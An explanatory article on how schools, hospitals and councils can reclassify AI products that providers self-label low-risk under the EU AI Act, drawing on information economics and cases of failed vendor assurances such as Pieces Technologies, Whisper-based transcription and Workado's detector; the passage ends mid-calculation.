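# How schools, hospitals and councils can reclassify AI products that providers label low-risk

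## What a low-risk label is and who gives it

A low-risk label is a provider's statement that its artificial intelligence (AI) product belongs in a low-risk class. The statement may be a legal classification, a clause in a contract or a line in a brochure. Providers usually assign the label themselves, often without any outside examiner. Schools, hospitals and local councils that use the product with pupils, patients and residents can reclassify it, which means deciding to treat it as riskier than its label for their own use.

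Many of these products run on a foundation model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models. Developers train these large models for a wide range of tasks, and other companies build products on them. The same model can summarise a recipe or a child-protection file, so the risk depends largely on how people use it.

The European Union adopted the EU AI Act, Europe's main law on the subject, in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that calls its product "not high-risk" in 2026 is therefore classifying it under rules that do not apply yet.

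### Three invented products

The examples that follow are fictional, but each has a label and a planned use that do not quite fit together.

A school wants to buy a study assistant for pupils aged 11 to 16. It explains homework in a chat window, sets practice questions and logs each pupil's answers. The provider's website carries a "low-risk AI" badge, and its terms of use forbid customers from using the product to grade pupils. But its brochure shows a teacher's dashboard with a predicted grade beside each pupil's name. The provider has written no legal assessment because it believes revision help is not on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. The school plans to let pupils revise with the assistant and let teachers look at the dashboard when placing pupils in maths groups.

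A hospital is considering a tool for its outpatient clinics that records consultations and drafts clinical notes for doctors to correct and sign. Its provider has declared it a medical device of the lowest class, and the instructions describe only documentation. Doctors can ask for changes to the draft in a text box beside it. Several already intend to use the box to ask which diagnoses would fit what the patient has just described.

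A council wants a care-record summariser that condenses years of case notes on an adult receiving home care into one page. The provider has classed it as not high-risk under the AI Act, arguing that a summary only helps prepare for a social worker's own assessment. The contract repeats that classification. Social workers are to read the page before they decide how many hours of care a person gets, and on busy days some of them will read nothing else.

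### Who sees what along the supply chain

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the two roles that matter most to a buyer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, as a school, hospital or council would. The provider may also be the developer of the underlying foundation model, but often that is another company. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides these roles more finely into foundation-model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further on narrower material), integrators and deployers.

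The developer knows the most about the model, including what went into its training and how it performed in tests. Article 53 requires developers to share some of this information. European and national authorities can request the full technical documentation. Companies that build the model into their products receive less. Annex XII sets the minimum they must be given, which includes the model's intended tasks, the rules on acceptable use, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data. The public gets a summary of the training content, and Article 53 entitles a school or council to nothing more. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, don't have to provide the documentation for authorities or companies unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

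The provider knows what tests it ran and what it added to the model, such as standing instructions, filters on answers and connections to records. But if another company made the model, the provider may lack direct or full access to information about that company's work. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. Often a cloud company that rents out models from many developers sits between the two, so the provider has a contract with the cloud company but not with the developer. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and several members supported or contributed to the series. These ties are a reason to be careful with the paper's policy advice, but less of a reason to doubt its description of who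 has a contract with whom.

Providers also see little of what customers do. Schnurr (2026) observes in a companion paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, that even a provider with a fairly small customer base may have little idea how those customers use the system. The deployer knows much more about its use. The council, for example, knows which social worker reads the summary, about whom, how much time she has and what she decides afterwards. But it cannot see how the product works inside and may not notice when that changes. In one of Schnurr's hypothetical cases, a vendor of recruiting software replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the rankings shifts significantly even though the customer has changed nothing.

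The label therefore comes from the party in the middle, which knows the model partly at second hand and the use hardly at all.

### Legal classes, contract clauses and sales claims

The AI Act has no class called "low-risk". The Parliament's briefing lists four levels: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and minimal or no risk, which the Act leaves unregulated. The legal label under the Act is therefore "not high-risk", which covers everything from a spam filter to a chatbot that must tell people they are talking to a machine.

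Providers decide for themselves whether to label a product low-risk. Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III is normally high-risk, but the article sets out four conditions under which the provider can exempt it. A provider that uses this exemption must write down its assessment before the product goes on the market, register the system and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The article gives customers no right to read the assessment. The 2026 amendments kept the duty to register but reduced the information that providers must enter, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

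The summariser's provider is on this path, so there is a written argument that somebody could examine. The study assistant's provider is not, because it believes its product falls outside the list, and Article 6 requires documentation only for systems on the list. The two labels look alike to a buyer, although the study assistant's may be based only on a short conversation.

European medical-device law also lets makers of devices in the lowest class, Class I, generally declare conformity themselves, while higher classes need an outside body. The hospital's tool therefore has a legal class, but usually nobody independent has confirmed that the class is correct.

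A contractual statement is a promise to the buyer. When the summariser's provider writes into the contract that the product is not high-risk, the council may be able to claim damages if the statement turns out to be false and the wording is firm enough. The promise binds only the provider and the council. They cannot change the product's legal class by agreement, and a regulator can ignore what they agreed.

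The "low-risk AI" badge on the study assistant is a marketing claim, the loosest sort of label. It might refer to the AI Act, to data security or to nothing in particular, so the school would have to ask what it means. Sales material still has legal weight, because Article 3 counts it among the documents that determine what a product is for. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission says that a provider cannot keep a product out of the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service if its examples or general presentation promote those uses. So the picture of predicted grades in the brochure could outweigh the ban on grading in the terms. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with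 authority.

### Intended purpose and actual use

Both legal classes in these examples depend on the product's intended purpose, which the provider chooses. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law of July 2026, narrows the term "safety component" but likewise makes whether an AI system has a safety function depend on the purpose its provider has determined.

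Classifying a product by its stated purpose is practical because the provider has to do it before the first customer uses the product. The provider can test the product for that purpose, but not for every use that schools might later think of.

Harm, however, comes from what people do with the product. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Both change with how the product is used, while its label stays the same. Suppose the summariser leaves out a note about a fall at night. A social worker who reads the summary to prepare for a visit will probably hear about the fall from the person or the family, and the omission will do little harm. If she reads it to decide whether the person still needs someone in the house overnight, she may withdraw that care before anyone mentions the fall.

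The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. A fair example is the hospital's doctors using the text box for help with a puzzling patient. But the Commission's draft keeps such misuse distinct from the intended purpose, and the intended purpose determines the classification.

This arrangement is harder to apply to products with many uses. A general assistant has hundreds of purposes, unlike a dedicated exam-marking program, which has one obvious purpose. Schnurr points out that such general systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment (the formal check of a high-risk system against the Act's requirements), which would fix a purpose that later uses could be compared with. In one of his cases, university staff use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade students'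 papers by hand against those answers. The assistant doesn't grade the papers, but its sample answers affect every mark. In another case, a company gives all employees the same assistant. Personnel staff start by using it to summarise CVs, and some go on to compare candidates with it, although nobody decided to buy a recruitment system. Schnurr finds the legal position unclear in both cases.

The Commission's draft puts the burden of excluding high-risk uses on the provider. If the provider presents a system as suitable for many kinds of contexts and does not consistently exclude those uses, the system's intended purpose includes them and it counts as high-risk, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Schnurr worries that if a slight connection to a sensitive use were enough, many ordinary organisations that deploy AI would take on a provider's duties, which he thinks would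 be disproportionate. The worry is reasonable, but a high threshold leaves the university's students with no more protection than if the assistant were used for a trivial task.

AI agents plan and carry out tasks with tools such as search engines or office software. An agent with access to an organisation's files may take a step that contributes to a high-risk purpose that nobody assigned it. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that such systems fit neither the Act's high-risk category nor its category for general-purpose models, and that much of the risk increasingly depends on choices about deployment. If that is right, deployers will learn less and less from a provider's description of its product about the risk they are taking on.

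### What "reclassification" can mean

People use "reclassify" for three different acts, and an organisation that confuses them can make an accusation or admission it didn't intend.

In its plain sense, reclassification is an internal decision. The council may conclude that a one-page summary isn't enough to justify cutting someone's care, and require staff to read the full record before any reduction. It can do this without anyone's permission and without showing that anyone has broken a rule. The provider's label and the legal class stay the same.

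A deployer may instead argue that the provider got the law wrong. The council might say that a summary on which care hours depend does more than prepare an assessment, so the provider should not have used the filter. It can raise this with the provider or with a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but it cannot settle the question. Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt a provider's use of the filter evaluates the system. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to make it comply with the Act, and the provider must correct every such system it has made available in the Union. The decision therefore affects all the provider's customers, unlike a council's internal rule, which applies only to its own staff. A provider that misclassified its product to avoid the requirements faces a fine.

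Finally, the provider may have labelled its product correctly, but the deployer's own use moves it into a higher class. If a deployer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, Article 25 treats the deployer as the provider from then on, with the provider's duties.

The school's maths groups show how similar mislabelling by a provider and a change of purpose by a school can be. This example assumes that placing pupils with the help of predicted grades is a high-risk use. If the brochure promotes the dashboard for that kind of decision, the use is arguably part of the intended purpose, and the provider has mislabelled its product. If the brochure had not mentioned the dashboard and all the provider's materials had clearly excluded such decisions, teachers using it in the same way would be changing the purpose, and the responsibility could pass to the school.

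## How much the label tells a buyer

Economists who study information asymmetry, where a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does, have worked out fairly precisely when a buyer can rely on the seller's claims. A low-risk label meets few of those conditions.

### Lemons and credence goods

George Akerlof described the basic problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. The owner of a car knows whether it is a lemon, American slang for a bad car, but a buyer doesn't and will pay only what an average car is worth. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so some stop selling. The average car on the market is then worse, so buyers offer even less, and more good cars leave the market.

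Some invented figures show how this could happen with study assistants. Suppose a carefully tested one costs €100,000 to supply and is worth €120,000 to a group of schools, while a careless one costs €40,000 and is worth €50,000. Schools that can't tell them apart and expect equal numbers of each will pay at most €85,000, the average of the two values. The careful provider would lose €15,000 on every sale, so it would leave the market. Schools would then realise that only careless products remained and pay no more than €50,000. The careful provider would stay only if schools believed that at least about 71% of the products on offer were carefully tested.

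Akerlof thought that guarantees, brand names and licences could repair such markets. Brand names help most when buyers eventually find out what they bought, as the owner of a lemon does within months. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni described what they called credence goods, whose quality a buyer can't judge even after using them, such as a repair that may not have been necessary.

AI products are partly credence goods, meaning that buyers can't fully judge their quality even after using them. Teachers will soon notice if the study assistant explains fractions badly, but they are much less likely to notice if it predicts grades too low for pupils who learned English late. Those pupils go into a lower maths group, cover less material and get lower marks, so the prediction looks right. The council has a similar problem. Someone who loses overnight care and then falls might have fallen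 anyway, and perhaps nobody will think to look for a note that the summary left out.

A product's legal class is easier to check than its quality, because the class depends largely on documents that the buyer can read. The school could compare the brochure with the AI Act's list of sensitive uses in an afternoon, but would need far longer to find out whether the predicted grades are fair.

### Costly signals and voluntary disclosure

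In 1973 Michael Spence explained that a good seller can still stand out by doing something that would be harder or more expensive for a bad seller. His example was education. If studying is harder for less able people, an employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. A website badge doesn't distinguish good providers from bad ones, because any provider can put one up for the same few euros. A promise to compensate the customer if the label proves false is a better signal, because it costs little if the provider has classified its product correctly and could ruin a provider that has not.

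Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that good sellers will disclose their quality even if nobody requires them to. Suppose four note-taking tools score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a test that hospitals trust. If no provider publishes its score, hospitals assume the average, which is 60. The providers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The two scores still hidden average 40, so the provider with 50 publishes as well. Hospitals can then infer that the one provider that hasn't published has the worst tool.

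Voluntary disclosure works only if providers have the evidence and can prove it cheaply, and if buyers notice when evidence is missing and assume the worst. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, found problems with each of these conditions in sales of AI to American local governments. They studied the FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, puts to vendors. They scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine vendors and ten officials. Although the form asks for performance results, 21 of the 39 vendors gave none, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Others gave figures that outsiders could not check, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. Vendors were most informative about what their products were for.

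Some vendors couldn't answer because their products ran on another company's model and they didn't know what had gone into its training. Others feared that competitors would get their answers through public-records requests. Vendors also faced few consequences for not answering. The coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, and one city finance specialist told the researchers that what mattered was whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

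The study covers performance and training data rather than legal risk classes, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how many low-risk labels are wrong. It does show why a lack of published test results is hard to interpret, since the provider may have poor results or its lawyers may have advised against publishing.

The companies that build the underlying models also tend to disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly ranking, gives developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The five ranked companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The index measures openness, so a provider could still mislabel a product built on a high-scoring model.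 It matters to the council mainly because the summariser's provider may have had little information about the underlying model when it wrote its assessment.

### What a provider gains and risks

A provider that labels its product low-risk saves money. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a study of German start-ups by the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe, cites an estimate that compliance for one high-risk product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. The estimate dates from 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft. The median start-up in the institute's data had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on its risk class, so the first-year cost would be about 9% to 22% of the money it had raised.

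A low label also helps sales. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by appliedAI, reports that, according to vendors, companies were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), a study of privacy labels on Apple's apps, also cites research in which labels disclosing that an app collected sensitive data reduced demand for it. A provider that honestly labels its product high-risk may therefore lose customers as well as pay for compliance.

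There are serious reasons to think most providers will label honestly anyway. Wesley Horion, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, thinks regulators deliberately chose self-assessment to reduce paperwork and avoid routine outside checks, and that it significantly raises the stakes for providers. A false label can bring a fine, a customer's claim for damages or an order to correct every copy sold. A company that sells to hundreds of councils also has a reputation to protect. appliedAI's 2023 study assumed that companies in doubt would tend to choose the high-risk class to avoid trouble. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that, in its experience, sharing more led to more opportunities with state and local governments.

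These arguments depend on how often somebody detects a false label. If a provider saves €216,000 with a false label and expects a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed €4.3 million to make the false label unprofitable. With a 50% chance, the threshold falls to €432,000. Reputation also depends on detection, since a provider loses its good name only if customers trace the harm to its product, and with credence goods they often can't. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody knows how often European authorities will catch a false label.

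### How often a low label is wrong

The figures in this example are illustrative. Of 1,000 products, 300 are high-risk under the AI Act and 700 are not. Providers label 60% of the high-risk products (180) and 95% of the others (665) as low-risk. Of these 845 low-risk labels, 180 are wrong, or about 21%.

The general formula needs three inputs. Let *h* be the share of all products that are high-risk, *m* the share of high-risk products that providers label low, and *c* the share of the other products that providers label low. Then:

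share of low labels that are wrong = (*h* × *m*) / (*h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × *c*)

A buyer who knew only that a product came from this market would put its chance of being high-risk at 30%. A low-risk label lowers that to 21%, a small change given that the label may determine whether anyone looks further. A high-risk label is much more informative. It raises the chance to 77%, because providers give it to 120 high-risk products and 35 others.

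A low label is more informative when *m*, the share of high-risk products labelled low, is further below *c*, the share of harmless products labelled low. Suppose *c* is 95%. If providers label only 10% of high-risk products low, about 4% of low labels are wrong, and a busy school could reasonably rely on them for minor uses. If *m* is also 95%, 30% of low labels are wrong, which is the same as the share of high-risk products overall, so the label gives the buyer no information.

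Checking a label can be worthwhile even if the label is probably right. If there is a 21% chance that it is wrong, a check that reliably catches wrong labels is worthwhile when it costs less than about a fifth of the harm it would prevent. For the council, the cost of a few days of a lawyer's time is small compared with the harm of wrongly withdrawing someone's care.

The calculation counts only labels that are legally wrong. A correctly labelled product, like the hospital's tool, can still be risky in use.

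### How many products are high-risk

In 2021 the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Later counts were higher, but they were based on different samples and different versions of the law.

appliedAI's 2023 study is now of historical interest, because it applied the drafts of the AI Act. Its team took 106 examples of AI systems for company functions, such as purchasing and customer service, from a public library. They put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in the low-risk class, and found 40% unclear. One system might have been prohibited. Depending on how the unclear cases turned out, the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The team worked from short descriptions and providers took no part in the classification, so the study can't show whether providers label honestly. It does show how much room the drafts left for a provider to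 choose the answer it preferred.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe repeated the exercise with the final Act and 628 German AI start-ups. Five language models classified 2,451 uses described on the companies' websites, and human reviewers checked the results. The researchers then gave each start-up the class of its riskiest use. They couldn't classify 69 start-ups, and they classed 142 of the remaining 559 (25.4%) as high-risk. They also classed as high-risk 14 of 111 start-ups that build generative AI, the kind of product closest to the three examples in the first section.

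These figures probably overstate the share of individual products that are high-risk, because a start-up with one high-risk use and four harmless ones counts as high-risk. They also leave out the exemptions in Article 6, which could lower the count. However, the count may miss some high-risk uses, because companies write their websites to attract customers and may not mention awkward ones.

The table shows the formula's results for these counts, still assuming that providers label 60% of high-risk products and 95% of other products as low-risk. Both percentages are invented.

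| Products | High-risk share | Low labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI start-ups, 2026 | 13% | 8% |
| Company systems, 2023, clear cases only counted as high-risk | 18% | 12% |
| All classified start-ups, 2026 | 25% | 18% |
| Illustrative market | 30% | 21% |
| Company systems, 2023, unclear cases also counted as high-risk | 58% | 47% |
| Human-resources systems, 2023 | 90% | 85% |

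The last row covers only ten systems, nine of them high-risk, but it shows why an average for the whole market can mislead a buyer. Buyers should start from the share of high-risk systems among products used for the same kind of decision. None of the 14 marketing tools in the 2023 study was clearly high-risk, so a low-risk label on a tool that writes newsletters is probably right. The council's summariser is more like a recruitment tool because it influences how much care people get, so the council should expect a higher chance that its label is wrong than the market average suggests.

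The 60% figure is unlikely to be the same for every kind of product, however. Most makers of recruitment software probably know that the Act lists recruitment, so fewer of them may try to label their products low-risk.

### How often providers get it wrong

The share of high-risk products that providers label low-risk is the hardest input to find. To measure it, researchers would need to compare a sample of labels with a reliable classification of the same products. Studies of self-classification in other settings give some idea of what goes wrong, but none measures this share for the AI Act.

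Some wrong labels are honest mistakes. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify real AI projects with an online questionnaire. Another 67 then used an improved version on their own, and 21 of them had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether other EU product laws cover the system and require an outside examination. Answering it requires detailed knowledge of some 20 laws. In the observed sessions, several people answered questions about prohibited practices by imagining how somebody might misuse the system, although the questions were about its intended use. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help.

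The researchers didn't compare the answers with a correct classification, so the 21 people who struggled may have reached the right classification, and some of the other 46 may have reached the wrong one. The company has more than 100,000 employees, and the questionnaire came with definitions, examples and an expert to contact. The makers of the study assistant may have had none of these when they decided that revision help wasn't on the list.

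New York City has a longer record of organisations deciding for themselves whether a law applies to them. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers using the same tool can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the law applies. The summariser's provider relies on a similar distinction when it argues that a summary only prepares for a social worker's assessment.

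For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students from Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Of 26 employers that answered a later query, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right, since an employer that uses no tool covered by the law has nothing to publish. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover. A buyer looking at a product without a high-risk label is in much the same position.

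Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators begin to suspect discrimination. An impact ratio compares a tool's selection rate for one group with its rate for the group it selects most often. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the fine for not publishing. The New York study covers employers rather than providers, and mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so its percentages don't apply to AI Act labels. But providers have the same reason to withhold bad results.

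The city did little to correct this at first. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. One in 17 is about 6%, close to the 5% chance of detection in the earlier example. Complaints did not make up for the weak reviews, because three quarters of the test calls about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

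Enforcement can improve. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since received more money and staff and, under a new commissioner, is enforcing consumer and worker protection law more aggressively in general. If European authorities do the same, labels may become more reliable, but a council that signs a contract in 2026 can't count on that yet.

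Studies of Apple's app privacy labels show what directly checking a self-declared label would involve. Apple asks developers to declare which data their apps collect and what they use it for. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 apps with what the software did with users' data, documented labels that didn't match and looked for the causes. *Honesty is the Best Policy* compared labels with the apps' privacy policies instead, which made it possible to cover roughly a hundred times as many apps. But a privacy policy is also the developer's own statement, so it can agree with the label even when both are wrong.

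The same goes for a school that compares the study assistant's badge with its brochure. Researchers can find an app's data flows by examining the software itself, but not how a council's social workers use a summary.

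## Products whose providers' assurances failed

In most known cases where a provider's assurance about an AI product failed, the assurance was about accuracy or safety, not a formal legal class. These cases still matter for low-risk labels, because buyers accept a label more readily when they believe the product rarely makes mistakes. For example, a council would worry more about its summariser's "not high-risk" class if it learned that one summary in fifty left out a fall.

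### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that writes running summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) said the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients in seven months. The company reported a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (a hallucination is a statement that a model makes up), guaranteed a low rate by contract and expected to get below one severe error per million summaries.

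The figure that got the company into trouble was a hundred times lower, at less than 1 per 100,000. In a million summaries, the first figure allows up to 1,000 severe errors and the second only 10. Both could be true if the product improved in between, or if the company began counting fewer errors as severe. A hospital couldn't tell which had happened without knowing how the company defined a severe error.

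At least four major Texas hospitals sent Pieces their patients' data in real time and gave staff the resulting summaries. Pieces' customers used the summaries for tasks including handovers and discharge planning. The 2023 press release also quoted the chief medical officer of a hospital near Houston, who saw it as a good sign that clinicians made few edits. It may have been, but clinicians also make few edits when they don't check the summaries against the record.

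The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company in September 2024, saying in a press release that state investigators had found its figures "likely inaccurate" and thought they may have deceived hospitals. The press release gives no error rate from the investigators, so people outside the case can't tell how much higher the true rate may have been than the advertised one.

The settlement carries no fine and lasts five years. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces must define any accuracy measure it advertises and disclose how it calculates the result. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and about misuses that make errors more likely.

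Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also objected that the settlement agreement never mentions the safety of its products, and that the industry has no common scale for how severe a hallucination is. The last point is fair, but it also gives hospitals a reason to put little weight on the rate, since they had nothing to compare it with. The backing of other hospitals was not independent evidence either. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that two health systems had taken a prominent part in a $25 million investment in the company, announced about a week before the settlement.

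A hospital could have found the weakness in Pieces' claim before signing by asking what the company meant by "severe" and how many summaries anyone had checked against the full patient record. To support a rate of 1 per 100,000, the company would have needed hundreds of thousands of these checks.

### Medical transcription built on Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in 2022. In its documentation, OpenAI advises against using the model to support decisions where errors could have serious consequences. Other companies, including Nabla, built medical products on it anyway. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using Nabla's tool to transcribe and summarise consultations. Nabla, which had trained the model further on medical language, told the news agency it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem.

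Hospitals relied on Nabla's adaptation and on doctors to correct the draft. But the tool deleted the recording, so doctors could check the draft only against their memory.

Allison Koenecke and colleagues had meanwhile tested Whisper itself on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings that focuses on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to the summary of this 2024 study in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful (roughly one per 260 clips), for example because they added violence or made up associations.

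The rate in a clinic may be lower, because most patients don't have aphasia and Nabla had modified the model. But a clip is much shorter than a consultation. If a consultation consisted of 50 clips and each had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of invented text somewhere in the transcript would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A hospital given a 1% error rate therefore needs to know whether it applies to clips or to whole consultations.

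Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Consultations have many such pauses, for example while a doctor listens to someone's chest. The same paper cites a test in which a later version of the model, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. The rate depends heavily on the sounds tested. On another set of clips without speech, Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for large-v3 in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). They reduced this to 27.3% by changing the model's internal signals, but this slightly increased errors on real speech.

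Some of the phrases that Whisper makes up are easy to remove. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a list of the most common ones, which a provider can use to filter transcripts. Such a list can catch a stray subtitle credit but is much less likely to catch an invented symptom, because it looks like the rest of a medical note.

In response to the 2024 reports, OpenAI said that it was studying how to reduce hallucinations and that it used researchers' findings when updating its models. But the problem extends beyond Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that developers trained other speech models, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. A provider could therefore truthfully tell a hospital that its product doesn't use Whisper, even though the product's model was trained on Whisper's output.

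Hospitals could have read OpenAI's warning before buying the tool, if they knew which model it used. During a trial, they could also have kept the recordings, with patients' consent, and compared a sample with the notes, especially around pauses.

### A false diabetes record in London

A smaller British case shows what can happen when a clinic relies on staff to catch errors. Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that a London patient was invited to a diabetes screening although he didn't have diabetes. His record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, that listed diabetes and suspected heart disease and gave a made-up hospital address. The patient had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but according to Patient Safety Learning, the summary described chest pain and probable angina and didn't mention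 tonsillitis.

A representative of the National Health Service (NHS) told Fortune magazine that the practice made limited, supervised use of AI and called the incident a one-off human error. The tool wrote the summary, although human error may explain why it wasn't stopped, as it should have been. A single case can't show how often Annie makes such mistakes, or that Anima made a false claim about the tool.

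The patient discovered the error himself, after an unexpected letter led him to ask for his records. The practice could have found it first by comparing a few summaries each week with the hospital letters they were based on. The council's summariser needs a similar check, but it would be harder because a social worker would have to read years of notes instead of one letter.

### The Los Angeles chatbot "Ed"

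In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the United States, unveiled Ed, a chatbot that the start-up AllHere had built to help pupils and their families. The district itself made some of the grandest promises about Ed. Education Week (2024) reported that Superintendent Alberto Carvalho called it a "game changer" that would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before".

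The district agreed to pay AllHere up to $6 million over five years, so it relied on the company to stay in business as well as to build a good chatbot. Within months, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, its founder had left and the district had switched off the chatbot, Ed. A whistleblower from the company had also raised serious privacy concerns.

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged the founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud and identity theft. *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege* (Fittes, 2024) puts the alleged loss to investors at nearly $10 million. According to LA School Report, prosecutors also allege that she alone controlled what the company told its customers and board. The accusations in the indictment concern what investors heard about the business. They don't show that Ed gave pupils wrong or dangerous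 answers, or that AllHere misled the district about the chatbot's safety.

AllHere went bankrupt after the district had paid it $3 million. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that, at the time of the indictment, the district still hoped to rescue the chatbot. In late February 2026 the FBI carried out several searches, including one at a Florida property whose owner had worked with AllHere, and the district put Carvalho on paid leave. Carvalho did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2026). Neither the searches nor the leave is a finding of wrongdoing.

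Testing the chatbot's answers would not have revealed that the company was close to collapse. The district could have asked for audited accounts and spoken to the auditor without going through the founder. To check privacy, it could have entered records of imaginary pupils during a trial and asked AllHere to show which other companies received them. A school considering a study assistant from a small start-up needs both checks, because a correct risk label doesn't help much if the provider disappears mid-year with the pupils' answers.

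### Workado's AI-text detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. From at least November 2022 until June 2024, it advertised the tool as about 98% accurate, at one point 98.3%. It also claimed to have trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, gave a very different account in its *Complaint*, issued in final form in August 2025. Norwegian students, not Workado, had built and trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it on the internet. They wanted to detect machine-written academic text, so they trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic writing and ran no tests of its own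 on the marketing copy that its customers mostly submitted.

The students had also published results for non-academic writing. On a mix of human and AI texts, the model was right at best 74.5% of the time. It classified only 53.2% of the AI texts as AI.

The case only partly concerns schools. The FTC's complaint lists advertisers, marketers and students as the main target customers for Workado's AI detector, but it names no school that punished a pupil because of the tool. Workado's advertising warned that AI-detected writing could affect how professors graded essays, so a teacher might well have thought the detector suitable for checking homework.

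For a school, the most important number is how often a detector accuses an honest pupil. The complaint doesn't give it, but the other figures allow an estimate. Suppose both come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, and let *a* be the share of human texts that the model recognised correctly. Then:

(0.532 + *a*) / 2 = 0.745

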